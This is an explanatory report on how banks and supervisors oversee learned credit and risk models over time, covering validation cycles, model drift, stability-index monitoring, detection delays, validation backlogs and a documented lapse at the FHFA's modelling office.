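# Whether Institutions Can Sustain Human Oversight of Learned Models for Years

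## How a bank oversees a model after it goes into use

Banks use statistical models to decide who may borrow, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments to investigate for money laundering. Many of these are learned models, which means that a developer chooses the general form and a computer uses past data to estimate the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Learned models range from credit scorecards with a dozen inputs to large language models. Long after the developers finish their work, a model can become unreliable, or people can start using it in ways that nobody tested. Human oversight means keeping people in a position to notice and correct these problems.

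Banks have overseen models under written rules for decades, and government supervisors have inspected the results. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models. The guidance stayed in place until April 2026, when the OCC withdrew it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

If a bank approves a model today to estimate which small firms will fail to repay their loans, the model may well still be running in six years. By then, its developer may have left, and the person who first checked it may have forty other models to check. This makes it uncertain who will still be checking the model and what they will know about it.

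### What a credit model does

The model starts from facts about an applicant, such as its debts, its cash flow and its record of paying on time. Each fact carries a weight that the developer estimated from past loans, and the weighted sum is the score. In logistic regression, a common method, a formula turns the score *z* into a probability of default *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, a firm with a clean record scores −3.0, which gives a default probability of 4.7%. A missed payment in the past year adds 0.7, so an otherwise identical firm with one scores −2.3, which gives 9.1%. If the bank lends only below 6%, the first firm gets its loan and the second does not. The 0.7 reflects how borrowers behaved in some earlier period, and it stays the same until a person changes it, even if borrowers' behaviour has since changed (modellers call this drift). To find out whether 4.7%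 was right, the bank has to lend to many similar firms and count the defaults after a wait, typically a year, called the outcome lag.

A bank may use the same default probabilities in a capital model, which estimates the minimum capital that the law requires it to hold. It needs a supervisor's permission first, according to *Internal models*, a page by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Lower default estimates reduce the capital requirement, so the bank can benefit from an optimistic error for quite a while.

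Value-at-risk models forecast trading losses. A one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at the 99% level means losses should exceed €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The bank can compare each forecast with the actual result a day later. Transaction-monitoring models flag payments that may involve money laundering, and staff investigate the alerts.

### The oversight cycle

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models, including misusing them. For example, a model that is accurate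 for small firms becomes risky when somebody applies it to property developers.

Oversight of the small-firm model begins with an entry in the model inventory, the bank's list of its models. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects the entry to give the model's owner, range of application, approval date, restrictions, main weaknesses and later changes. It expects the inventory to include models bought from vendors too. American examiners, using the FDIC's checklist *Model Risk Management* (2025), also look for the names of the people who developed and validated the model, the dates of the last and next validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. If nobody recognises a system as a model and reports it to whoever keeps the inventory, it will have no next validation date on record.

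Validation comes next, usually before first use. People independent of the developers check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's estimates with real outcomes. They need statistical skill, some knowledge of lending to small firms, and documentation of the model. Under the ECB's guide, a qualified outsider should be able to understand the model from its documentation and replicate its development. This standard is demanding, but it is probably the most useful part of the guide for a model that may still be in use after its developer has left the bank.

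A validation may end in a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A manager or committee then decides whether the bank will use the model and within what limits. The people deciding need to read the model's limitations and have the authority to refuse it. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, but the bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. FDIC examiners check whether the bank is still using any model that failed validation, and ask why.

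Once the model is in use, staff monitor its inputs, its estimates and, as they occur, the defaults. For the small-firm model, they might compare predicted and actual default rates each quarter and set a limit on the acceptable gap. They should also count overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the model's output aside. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), since replaced, treated a high override rate as a frequent sign that a model needs revision. It also recommended early-warning measures for models whose outcomes take a long time to appear. This monitoring is of little use unless a named person receives the figures and knows what to do when one crosses the limit.

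Revalidation repeats the independent check after the model has gone into use. The ECB expects a validation every year for models that set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve sets no interval and lets timing depend on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A yearly review may not include new testing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC called for banks to review each model at least annually, but the review could simply affirm earlier validation work, and full validation was to follow "at some fixed interval" that each bank chose. A model reviewed last year may therefore have had weeks of new testing or only a sign-off on earlier work, and one has to read the report to tell which.

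When reviewers find a defect, they record it as a finding, with a severity, an owner and a deadline. A developer repairs the model, and somebody else should confirm that the repair worked. Repairs are slow even when they are legally required. After the inspections in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), which ran from 2016 to 2021, the ECB issued binding orders to fix defects, and about three quarters of these orders gave the bank a year or more. Where a defect had led a bank to underestimate its capital requirement, the ECB restricted the model's use or demanded a more conservative calculation before the repair was finished. Of the 253 decisions that followed the inspections, 74% contained at least one such limitation. A bank's own control staff need a similar power, since otherwise the bank keeps making loans at the wrong price while the developers repair the model.

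### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

Almost every step above calls for someone to criticise the model and be heard. Bankers call this effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's definition requires critics to have the expertise to analyse the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another. An expert analyst does not provide effective challenge if the lending department can ignore them, nor does a powerful committee if its members cannot follow the statistics.

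The people who use a model every day know the business and complain when its output looks wrong, but a bank cannot rely on them alone because they complain mainly about errors that hurt them. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that favours them, and that they tend to ignore parts of a model that do not affect their measured performance or pay. A loan officer with a sales target will object when the model turns down a good customer, but has little reason to object when it approves a bad one, particularly if the default is a year away.

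Banks therefore spread responsibility over three lines of defence, which the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) defines for banks internationally. The first line is the business line, here the small-firm lending department, which owns the risk and manages it day to day. The second line consists of the risk management and compliance functions. Risk managers measure and report risk independently of the business, and the people who validate models usually work in this line. The third line is internal audit, which assures the board that the arrangement works and that staff follow the policies.

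The ECB accepts smaller institutions having model developers and validators in the same unit, provided they are separate staff. It expects large and complex banks to choose the most robust separation, with two units that report to different senior managers.

Auditors check whether others validated the model on time, with the right skills and without pressure, rather than validating it again themselves. This avoids duplicate work, but timeliness is much easier to audit than the quality of a criticism. A validation team can deliver every report on schedule after it has stopped finding anything that matters. Two tests are more direct measures of quality. FDIC examiners ask whether they themselves found critical problems that the validators had missed. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. A long run without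 such a case is a reason to look harder, though it could mean either that the models are good or that the reviewers are timid.

### Lapsed, missing and relaxed controls

Suppose an inspector finds in 2032 that nobody has validated the small-firm model for four years. This could have happened in at least three ways, and they support different conclusions about whether oversight decays.

The bank may have validated the model every year until 2028 and then stopped because the team shrank or other work seemed more urgent. This is a lapse, meaning that a control people once carried out has weakened or ended. Or the bank may never have had a working revalidation process and checked the model in 2028 only to get it approved, which would not be a lapse. The remaining possibility is that someone with the authority to do so decided that this model needed less frequent checks.

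Supervisors relax controls too. The ECB (2026) announced in March that it would assess changes to banks' credit risk models after banks make them rather than before. According to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes*, from 1 October 2026 banks may put material changes into use shortly after applying, and such changes no longer automatically trigger an on-site investigation. If a new model would lower a bank's capital requirement, the ECB limits the reduction until it has inspected the model. This limit is good evidence that the ECB relaxed the control deliberately rather than through neglect, since someone considered what could go wrong under the looser rule. The OCC has also told community banks that its guidance does not require them to validate models every year. If a community bank now skips a yearly validation, the gap in its records will look the same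 as one left by neglect.

Four measures help to tell the patterns apart, and a bank with a decent inventory can take them from its own records.

| Measure | Lapse | Control never established | Control deliberately relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last validation | Regular dates, then a missed one without a recorded reason | No date, or only the one before first use | A longer interval, with a dated decision behind it |
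| Share of models in use with a current validation | Falls from a level the bank once reached | Was never high, or is unknown because the inventory is incomplete | Falls when the rule changes, and only for the models it covers |
| Overdue findings | Grow in number and age; old findings recur | No deadlines or central tracking, so nothing counts as overdue | An authorised person extends deadlines and records why |
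| Time from warning to action | Lengthens from one warning to the next | No limit or named recipient, so nobody can measure it | A recorded decision raises the limit or allows a slower response |

Reviewers need to know the history behind these measures, because a bank may have a good reason for using a model with old data. In 2023 many European default models contained no data from the COVID-19 pandemic, because most banks had postponed recalibration, the re-estimation of a model's figures on newer data. The ECB (2023) judged the delay consistent with the principles of the European Banking Authority, which wanted banks to assess any fall in default rates carefully before building it into their models.

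A lapse can also be mistaken for a deliberate relaxation. A bank that has fallen behind on validation can lengthen the interval between reviews so that they no longer count as overdue, and its records will then show a deliberate change in policy. If the bank made the change after missing the original dates, and did not add monitoring or limit the model's use, the delay was more likely a lapse.

### Why the public record overrepresents bad cases

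Nearly all public evidence on these questions comes from inspections, enforcement actions and failures. A bank that revalidates its models on time for fifteen years publishes nothing about it. The public record therefore overrepresents problems, and counting cases in it does not give the rate at which oversight decays across all banks.

This problem affects the ECB's targeted review least. Its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks, covering essentially every large euro-area bank with internal models. They raised more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of which were high severity. For loans to households and small firms, 67% of the investigations led to at least one high-severity finding on the estimates of default probability. The ECB still concluded that banks could continue to use their internal models to calculate capital requirements, with restrictions on some.

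Even this evidence gives no rate of decay, mainly because the review covered a single point in time and nobody had counted the same defects in the same models five years earlier. The inspectors also chose the most material credit models and the topics most likely to cause unjustified differences between banks. Some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or national authorities had read them differently, so a bank could receive a finding for not doing something it had not known was required.

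Later inspections may be harder to generalise from, because under the rules of October 2026 the ECB investigates models on site mainly where it sees higher risk. That is a sensible use of inspectors, but it makes the inspected models a poor sample. The ECB also acknowledges, in its annual report on supervision in 2025, that the effects of its work may not appear directly in data, may arrive late and may have outside causes. Calculating a rate of decay would require the four measures above for the same models every year, at banks that were not chosen because they looked troubled.

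## How credit models drift and how long it takes to notice

A bank can complete every step of the oversight cycle on time and still use an inaccurate model for years, because the defaults that would reveal the error arrive slowly and in small numbers. To judge whether a late correction was a lapse, one needs a rough idea of how long a diligent bank would have taken.

### Three causes of drift

A credit model estimates P(y | x), the probability that an applicant will later default (y) given what the bank knows about the applicant (x).

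One cause of drift is a change in the population, P(x). If the small-firm lender opens branches in a new region, it may start to receive applications from younger firms with short records. The model may still be right about each type of firm, but its estimates for young firms are less reliable because the development data included few of them.

The relation between inputs and default, P(y | x), can also change. In a recession, firms with clean records run out of cash too, so a missed payment should perhaps add less to the score than the 0.7 in the earlier example. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses the standard names, covariate drift for a change in the population and concept drift for a change in the relation. It also includes prior drift, a change in the overall share of borrowers who default. Any of these changes can happen suddenly, for example after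 a new regulation, build up over years, or recur with the seasons.

The remaining cause of drift is that people change their behaviour in response to the model. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of lenders in Kenya, describes a lender that set credit limits partly from account activity. Customers worked out that moving more money through their accounts raised their limits, and the lender had to add other criteria, including a check on what customers could afford. In the data, this kind of change may look like a shift in the population or in the relation between inputs and default. The cause still matters because refitting the model may only give customers another input to manipulate.

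### When people respond to the model

The best-known evidence comes from American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit records. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime loans from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had securitised, or sold on to investors who then bore the losses. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

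Investors could check a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned in an interview, such as that the applicant might soon lose a job. A lender had good reason to pay for that kind of knowledge if it kept its loans, but much less if it sold them, because investors didn't consider it and their default models didn't include it.

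Rajan and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans. Its inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income. They then froze the weights and predicted which loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the gap widened as securitisation grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low.

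| Year of loan | Under-prediction, weights frozen in 2000 | Under-prediction, refitted each year | Refitted, with actual later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

The last column tests a rival explanation, that borrowers defaulted because house prices fell. Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known when making the loan, and roughly half of the remaining error persisted. Falling prices also cannot explain the error on the 2004 loans, because the national house price index did not fall over the following two years.

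Other results fit the lost-knowledge explanation. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on these loans, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. For loans made from 2003 on, the errors were larger for borrowers who had provided little documentation, the group for whom an interview would have helped most. As a control, the economists predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier loans, and the average error was close to zero. However, those years were economically calm as well as low in securitisation, which weakens the control.

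*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that securitisation fully explains why credit models drift. Using mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, Kiefer and Mayock trained a model on each year's loans and tested it on every other year's. A model trained on 2006 loans under-predicted defaults among 2007 loans by 37% for house purchases and 52% for refinancing. The errors stayed large after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues had studied almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think the models fail on other years' loans because credit scores and loan-to-value ratios stand in for later events, such as a lost job or a fall in the house's value, and their link to those events varies with the economy.

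The two studies are compatible. Mortgage models seem to drift whenever the economy changes much, and in the subprime market lenders' response to securitisation made the drift considerably worse.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told Congress that at the start of 2008 many of the two companies' credit models "substantially under-predicted credit losses". The companies, which buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, learned of the error after making the purchases. *Despite FHFA's Recognition of Significant Risks* (2020), from the FHFA Office of Inspector General, repeats the finding and reports that improvements came only after the companies had taken on hundreds of billions of dollars in risky loans. The finding gives neither the size of the error nor its cause, so it is better evidence of the delay than of any particular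 kind of drift.

In German banks, the people whose behaviour changed worked for the institution that ran the model. From 2007, these banks could base the capital they held against loans on their own default models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) followed 45 banks that chose to do this. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the estimated default probability affected a bank's capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. A firm could also have one loan of each kind at different banks, although its probability of default within a year should be the same at both.

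From 2008 to 2012, banks' estimates of the default rate averaged 1.8% for loans where the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% in each year. Where the estimate did not affect capital, it averaged 2.6%, and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the capital formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have had to hold €34.7 billion more capital for the loans where estimates affected capital, an increase of 76%.

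The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew they were risky. Yet staff do not seem to have simply lowered the figures, since the estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved under the new rules. The problem was in new lending, where loans from the year after the reform had default rates further above their estimates than loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people are rewarded for hitting it.

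German rules required banks to validate these models every year and to adjust them if the estimates did not match actual defaults, yet the gap was present in all five years of the data. Some under-prediction is normal in a downturn such as 2008 and 2009. In the recovery, however, the estimates that did not affect capital were a little too high, as one would expect, while those that did were still too low. Because the gap was there from the first year, annual validation seems never to have caught this error, rather than to have caught it at first and then lapsed.

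### What the stability index measures

Because defaults take so long to arrive, banks also monitor inputs and scores, which they have as soon as somebody applies. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes as the dominant tool in industrial practice. A modeller divides the scores into bands and records the share of borrowers that each band held when the bank built the model. With e for that expected share and a for the actual share today, the index is the sum over all bands:

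PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

No term is negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By convention, a value above 0.10 warrants attention and a value above 0.25 warrants action. The Bank of Russia treats anything above 0.25 as unacceptable, according to *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025).

Suppose a bank sorts borrowers into five risk bands, expecting 20% in each, and borrowers have since shifted towards the safer bands.

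| Band | Default rate | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 5.0% | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| 5 (safest) | 0.3% | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |

The total is about 0.084, below the 0.10 line. The predicted default rate for the whole portfolio has fallen from 2.0% to about 1.55%. If the population had instead moved towards the riskier bands by the same amounts, the predicted rate would have risen to about 2.45%, and the index would still be 0.084. Somebody has to look at the bands to see whether predicted risk has risen or fallen.

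A bigger gap in the index is that it doesn't include defaults. If every band keeps exactly 20% of the borrowers while the default rate in each rises by a quarter, taking the overall rate from 2.0% to 2.5%, the index is still zero. Something similar happened in the subprime market, where borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so monitoring that input alone would have suggested that borrowers were getting safer.

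The fixed thresholds also ignore the number of borrowers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, so it can be used as a statistical test. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of borrowers should stay below about 9.5 in 95% of cases, assuming five bands and a large original sample. With 2,000 borrowers, the example above gives 168, so the shift is certainly real even though the index is below the customary threshold. With 100 borrowers, chance alone would push the index above 0.10 about 4% of the time. Small bands can also distort the index. A band that should hold 0.5% of borrowers and now holds 4% adds 0.073 by itself.

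A statistical test does not settle what to do, however, because with large enough samples it detects tiny changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the argument that a change matters only if it is big enough to harm the scorecard's predictions. The review recommends a stricter limit where an inaccurate scorecard would expose the lender to larger losses. This is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance how much error the lender can tolerate.

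The index can move quickly. *CredWise* (2026) compared later loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, with the 2007 to 2016 loans used as training data. The index for the share of their card limits that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017, just under the lower threshold, to 0.331 in 2018, well over the upper one. The index for interest rates rose from 0.074 to 0.153 over the same period. *CredWise* rightly cautions that such shifts do not by themselves establish that a model has become worse.

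### Ranking and calibration

Once defaults arrive, a validator can run two separate checks on a model. One is ranking, or whether borrowers who default had higher predicted risk than those who repay. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of defaulters correctly flagged against the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Banks often quote the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing scores zero.

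Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual default rates. If a bank gives 1,000 firms a 2% probability of default, about 20 should default. A model can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated, because doubling every probability leaves their order unchanged. In the five-band example, the AUC is 0.73 when the default rate is 2.0%, and still 0.73 after every band's default rate rises by a quarter.

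At the German banks, models that affected capital requirements ranked borrowers somewhat better than the other models did, but their probability estimates were less accurate. A validator who looked only at ranking would have preferred these models.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found the same split in machine-learned models. They trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. (Random forests and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees.) The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The AUC did not fall for any method, and for gradient boosting it rose from 0.652 to 0.659, but the predicted probabilities of default were off by seven to eight percentage points on average.

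The team then added one constant to every score, chosen so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This recalibration reduced the average error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Training new models on 2016 loans improved the AUC by less than 0.02, so rebuilding them would have done little to improve ranking. But the constant was calculated from the 2016 defaults, which a lender would not have known when making the loans.

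A shift of this kind can change decisions without changing the ranking. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 to every score would raise the clean firm's default probability from 4.7% to 7.6%, above the 6% limit, so the bank would turn the firm down.

The LendingClub result has two weaknesses. When Shoeibi and colleagues planted artificial changes in the data, their tests clearly detected only the largest, and only for random forests, so they could have missed a subtle change in the relation between inputs and default. The dataset also leaves out loans that were still running when it was compiled. Recent loans that had already ended may not be typical, and leaving out the rest could explain part of the rise in the default rate. An ordinary bank has a similar problem when it judges recent loans before they have ended.

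### How long detection takes

Suppose a bank has 2,000 loans at the start of each year and a model that predicts a 2% default rate, but the true rate has risen to 2.5%. At the end of each year, the bank counts the defaults and tests whether there are too many for a 2% rate.

If the model's predicted default rate of 2% is right, the bank should expect 40 defaults a year among its 2,000 loans, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm at about 51 defaults, a count that would be reached in only about one year in twenty if the model were right. At the true rate of 2.5%, the bank should expect 50 defaults, and by the normal approximation the test detects the change about 47% of the time. If the years are independent, the average wait for the first alarm is 1 / 0.47, or about two years, and there is a 15% chance of no alarm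 after three.

How long it takes to notice drift in a credit model depends heavily on how many defaults occur. The median default estimate in the German data was 0.38%, and a portfolio of 2,000 loans at that rate produces fewer than eight defaults a year.

| Loans a year | Predicted and true default rate | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% and 2.5% | 433 | over 99% | 1 year |
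| 2,000 | 2% and 2.5% | 51 | 47% | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 0.38% and 0.475% | 13 | 16% | 6 years |

A large credit card lender will therefore notice drift within a year that a lender to solid medium-sized companies may miss for six years, even if their staff are equally careful. The second lender could lower its alarm threshold, but then healthy models would trigger it more often. Even at the 5% level, a bank with 100 healthy models should expect about five false alarms a year.

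These figures assume that defaults are independent, but firms in one region share customers and suppliers, and a recession hurts all of them at once. Suppose the economy alone moves the true default rate up or down by half a percentage point in a typical year. The standard deviation of the count then rises from 6.3 to about 11.8. If the bank keeps its alarm threshold at 51, a good model sets it off in roughly one year in five. To restore the rate of one false alarm in twenty years, the bank has to raise the threshold to about 60, and the test then has only about a 22% chance of catching the change in a given year. The average wait becomes four or five years. It may be longer still, because good years tend to come in runs and a drifted model can look fine throughout an expansion. When the alarm finally sounds in a recession, people can plausibly blame the economy.

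For new lending, the bank must also wait for outcomes. If it makes its 2,000 loans over a year and counts defaults within twelve months of each, it has complete results only at the end of the second year, which adds a year to every wait above. Counting missed payments instead of defaults gives earlier but less reliable evidence. Trading desks largely avoid this delay because they get results the next day.

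Staff then have to find out why the model is wrong, correct it, and get the new version validated and approved. The ECB's repair deadlines suggest that this often takes a year or more. Even if it skips no checks, the bank with 2,000 loans and a 2% default rate therefore takes about three years to get from the change to a corrected model if defaults are independent, and perhaps five or six if they are not.

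Small errors take longest to detect, but they also do less damage. Over three years, the bank in the example has about 30 more defaults than it priced for. The subprime errors were much larger. For 2,000 loans made in 2004, the frozen model would have predicted about 122 defaults, but 278 borrowers would have defaulted. Any test would have caught that as soon as the results were in. The delay came from the two-year default window, which for loans made at the end of 2004 closed at the end of 2006, after two more years of worse lending. Rajan and colleagues note that in November 2007 Standard & Poor's, which rated securities backed by these mortgages, raised its model's predicted defaults on undocumented loans by about 60%. Yet their own simple model was already under-predicting defaults on loans made in 2001, so there was an error to find several years earlier.

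### Can frequent retraining solve it?

The natural remedy for outdated models is to retrain them often. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a drift detector finds that the data have changed. With either, a bank may improve its model without the long wait for statistically significant evidence that the old one was wrong.

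There is decent evidence that frequent retraining helps. Refitting each year cut the subprime errors by about 40%. One large bank in Kenya updates its behavioural models every month for all its loan categories. Some Kenyan loans last only seven or 28 days, so a lender has one month's results early in the next. Frequent retraining is probably the best available answer to drift for such products.

Refitting helps less with mortgages and business loans, because the bank can learn only from loans whose outcomes it already has. The yearly refitting in the subprime study used outcomes that a real lender would not have had yet. Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on 2006 loans by training on loans made up to 2005, whose two-year results were not complete until the end of 2007. A lender that refitted its model at the start of 2006 would have had complete results only for loans made up to 2003.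 Kiefer and Mayock's test of a 2006 model on 2007 loans has the same problem. At the start of 2007, a lender's newest complete results would have been for 2004 loans. Among loans for house purchases, 3.5% of those made in 2004 defaulted, compared with 11.8% of those made in 2007.

A model fitted to recent data can also learn too much from the latest phase of the economy. Kiefer and Mayock's 2007 model over-predicted defaults on house purchase loans from 2015 by 363%. A lender using such a model would have turned away many good borrowers. Random forests, a machine learning method, were usually less accurate than logistic regression on loans from other years. Training on a mix of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forests. This is an argument for keeping loans from old recessions in the training data instead of always training on only the latest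 loans.

Results from fraud detection, where labels usually arrive faster, are mixed. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested an anomaly detector over four successive periods. An unchanged model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher, but each also declined in the periods after its retraining. Fraud became slightly rarer during the test, falling from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third periods. That makes fraud harder to find but probably explains only a small part of the decline.

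*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that most teams use rough rules to decide when to retrain a model, such as retraining every night, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when somebody notices a problem. The old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready.

The more serious risk for oversight is that retraining can hide drift from the people who are supposed to watch for it. If the bank retrains every year and resets the expected shares in the stability index each time, it compares each year only with the year before. Suppose the five-band population keeps moving at a steady pace, so that the riskiest band holds 16% after one year, 12% after two and 8% after three. The index is 0.020, 0.022 and 0.026 when measured against the previous year, so nobody receives a warning, but it is 0.020, 0.084 and 0.20 when measured against the original population. A bank that retrains should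 therefore keep the original baseline alongside the new one, which takes almost no extra work.

Retraining does not remove the incentives behind the German results either. A bank that gains from low estimates still gains from them after retraining, and developers make many choices in each refit that could tilt the result. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance lets each bank set its own policy for responding to a deteriorating model, and mentions overlays (manual adjustments to the output), recalibration and redevelopment. A reviewer can easily check a constant added to every score, but a complete retraining can change every weight. If a bank retrains monthly, a yearly validation examines only one of the year's twelve versions.

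## How scheduled revalidation lapses

Revalidation is a bank's best chance of finding an error that monitoring cannot detect, such as a wrong formula or a use that nobody tested. But it takes weeks of skilled work on a model that seems fine. To keep to its schedule, a bank first needs enough validators for the number of models it runs.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Let N be the number of models in use, T the interval between validations in years and h the hours that one validation takes. Let S be the number of validators and H the hours that each can spend on validation in a year. The team can keep to its schedule only if

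N × h / T ≤ S × H

A hypothetical bank that revalidates each of its 300 models every three years needs 100 validations a year. At 150 hours each, they take 15,000 hours, which is exactly what twelve validators supply if each works 1,250 hours a year on validation.

Now suppose the number of models grows by 10% a year and the team stays the same size. Growth near that rate is realistic. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports a survey of European banks in which validation volumes had risen by more than 10% over the past year. About 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation in the coming year.

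The validation team validates new models before it revalidates existing ones, because a business department is waiting to use each new model and nobody is waiting for a revalidation.

| Year | Models in use | First validations | Revalidations | Models overdue | Share with a current validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 330 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 91% |
| 2 | 363 | 33 | 67 | 63 | 83% |
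| 3 | 399 | 36 | 64 | 99 | 75% |
| 4 | 439 | 40 | 60 | 139 | 68% |
| 5 | 483 | 44 | 56 | 183 | 62% |

The team completes 100 validations every year, so a manager who tracks only that number won't notice a problem. But revalidations have fallen by almost half, and with 483 models, the average wait between validations is rising toward nearly five years, whatever the policy requires. To get back to three years, the bank would need 161 validations a year and about seven more validators, even if it never added another model. Clearing the 183 overdue models would take the present team almost two years, and about as many more would fall due in that time.

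Each postponement that adds to the backlog is easy to justify. Suppose that one revalidation in twenty finds a serious fault. A manager who postpones ten reviews saves 1,500 hours, more than one validator works in a year, and has a 60% chance that none of the ten models was faulty. If one was, the fault may take years to show up in defaults, and by then the manager may have moved to another job. Managers therefore come to believe from experience that postponing reviews is safe. At the same rate, though, about nine of the 183 overdue models would have serious faults.

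### The housing regulator's modelling office

An unusually well-documented lapse happened at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks. These banks lend to mortgage lenders. The FHFA's Office of Risk Analysis and Modeling uses models bought from outside firms to estimate how changes in interest rates would affect each bank, then compares the results with the bank's own estimates. The comparison helps examiners decide what to look into. One component model estimates prepayment, which is how quickly homeowners will pay off their mortgages early.

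The dates below come from *The Division of Federal Home Loan Bank Regulation Needs to Improve Controls* (2025), an audit by FHFA's inspector general of the office's controls during 2024. Benchmarking here means comparing a model's performance with market information, and backtesting means comparing its projections with what happened.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The FHFA tells the institutions it regulates to update their model inventories at least quarterly, validate models on a schedule and track their performance |
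| December 2014 | The FHFA's own quality assurance staff find that the modelling office has not formalised its procedures and that its records are inconsistent and hard to find |
| Until 2019 | In response, the office reviews its procedures every year |
| 2018 | The office updates its model inventory for the last time |
| 2021 | The office suspends benchmarking and backtesting of prepayment models |
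| 2022 | The main model gets its last independent validation, which leads to three low-priority recommendations, on procedures, benchmarking and backtesting |
| December 2022 | The FHFA issues further guidance on model risk to the Federal Home Loan Banks |
| 2024 | The office has no documented performance tracking, and all three recommendations from 2022 remain open |
| September 2025 | The inspector general publishes the audit |

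The FHFA's guidance applied to the banks and did not formally cover the agency's own office, but the auditors judged the office against it because it states the minimum the agency expects of others. In late 2022 the agency was asking more of the banks when its own office had already stopped doing several of the things the agency asked for.

An official gave the auditors two main reasons. Resources were short, and unusual markets, including several years of very low interest rates, had disrupted the historical data for performance tracking. The data problem is real, but it is a poor reason to stop checking altogether. Backtesting is more important in such markets because a prepayment model is most likely to be wrong when rates move outside their usual range.

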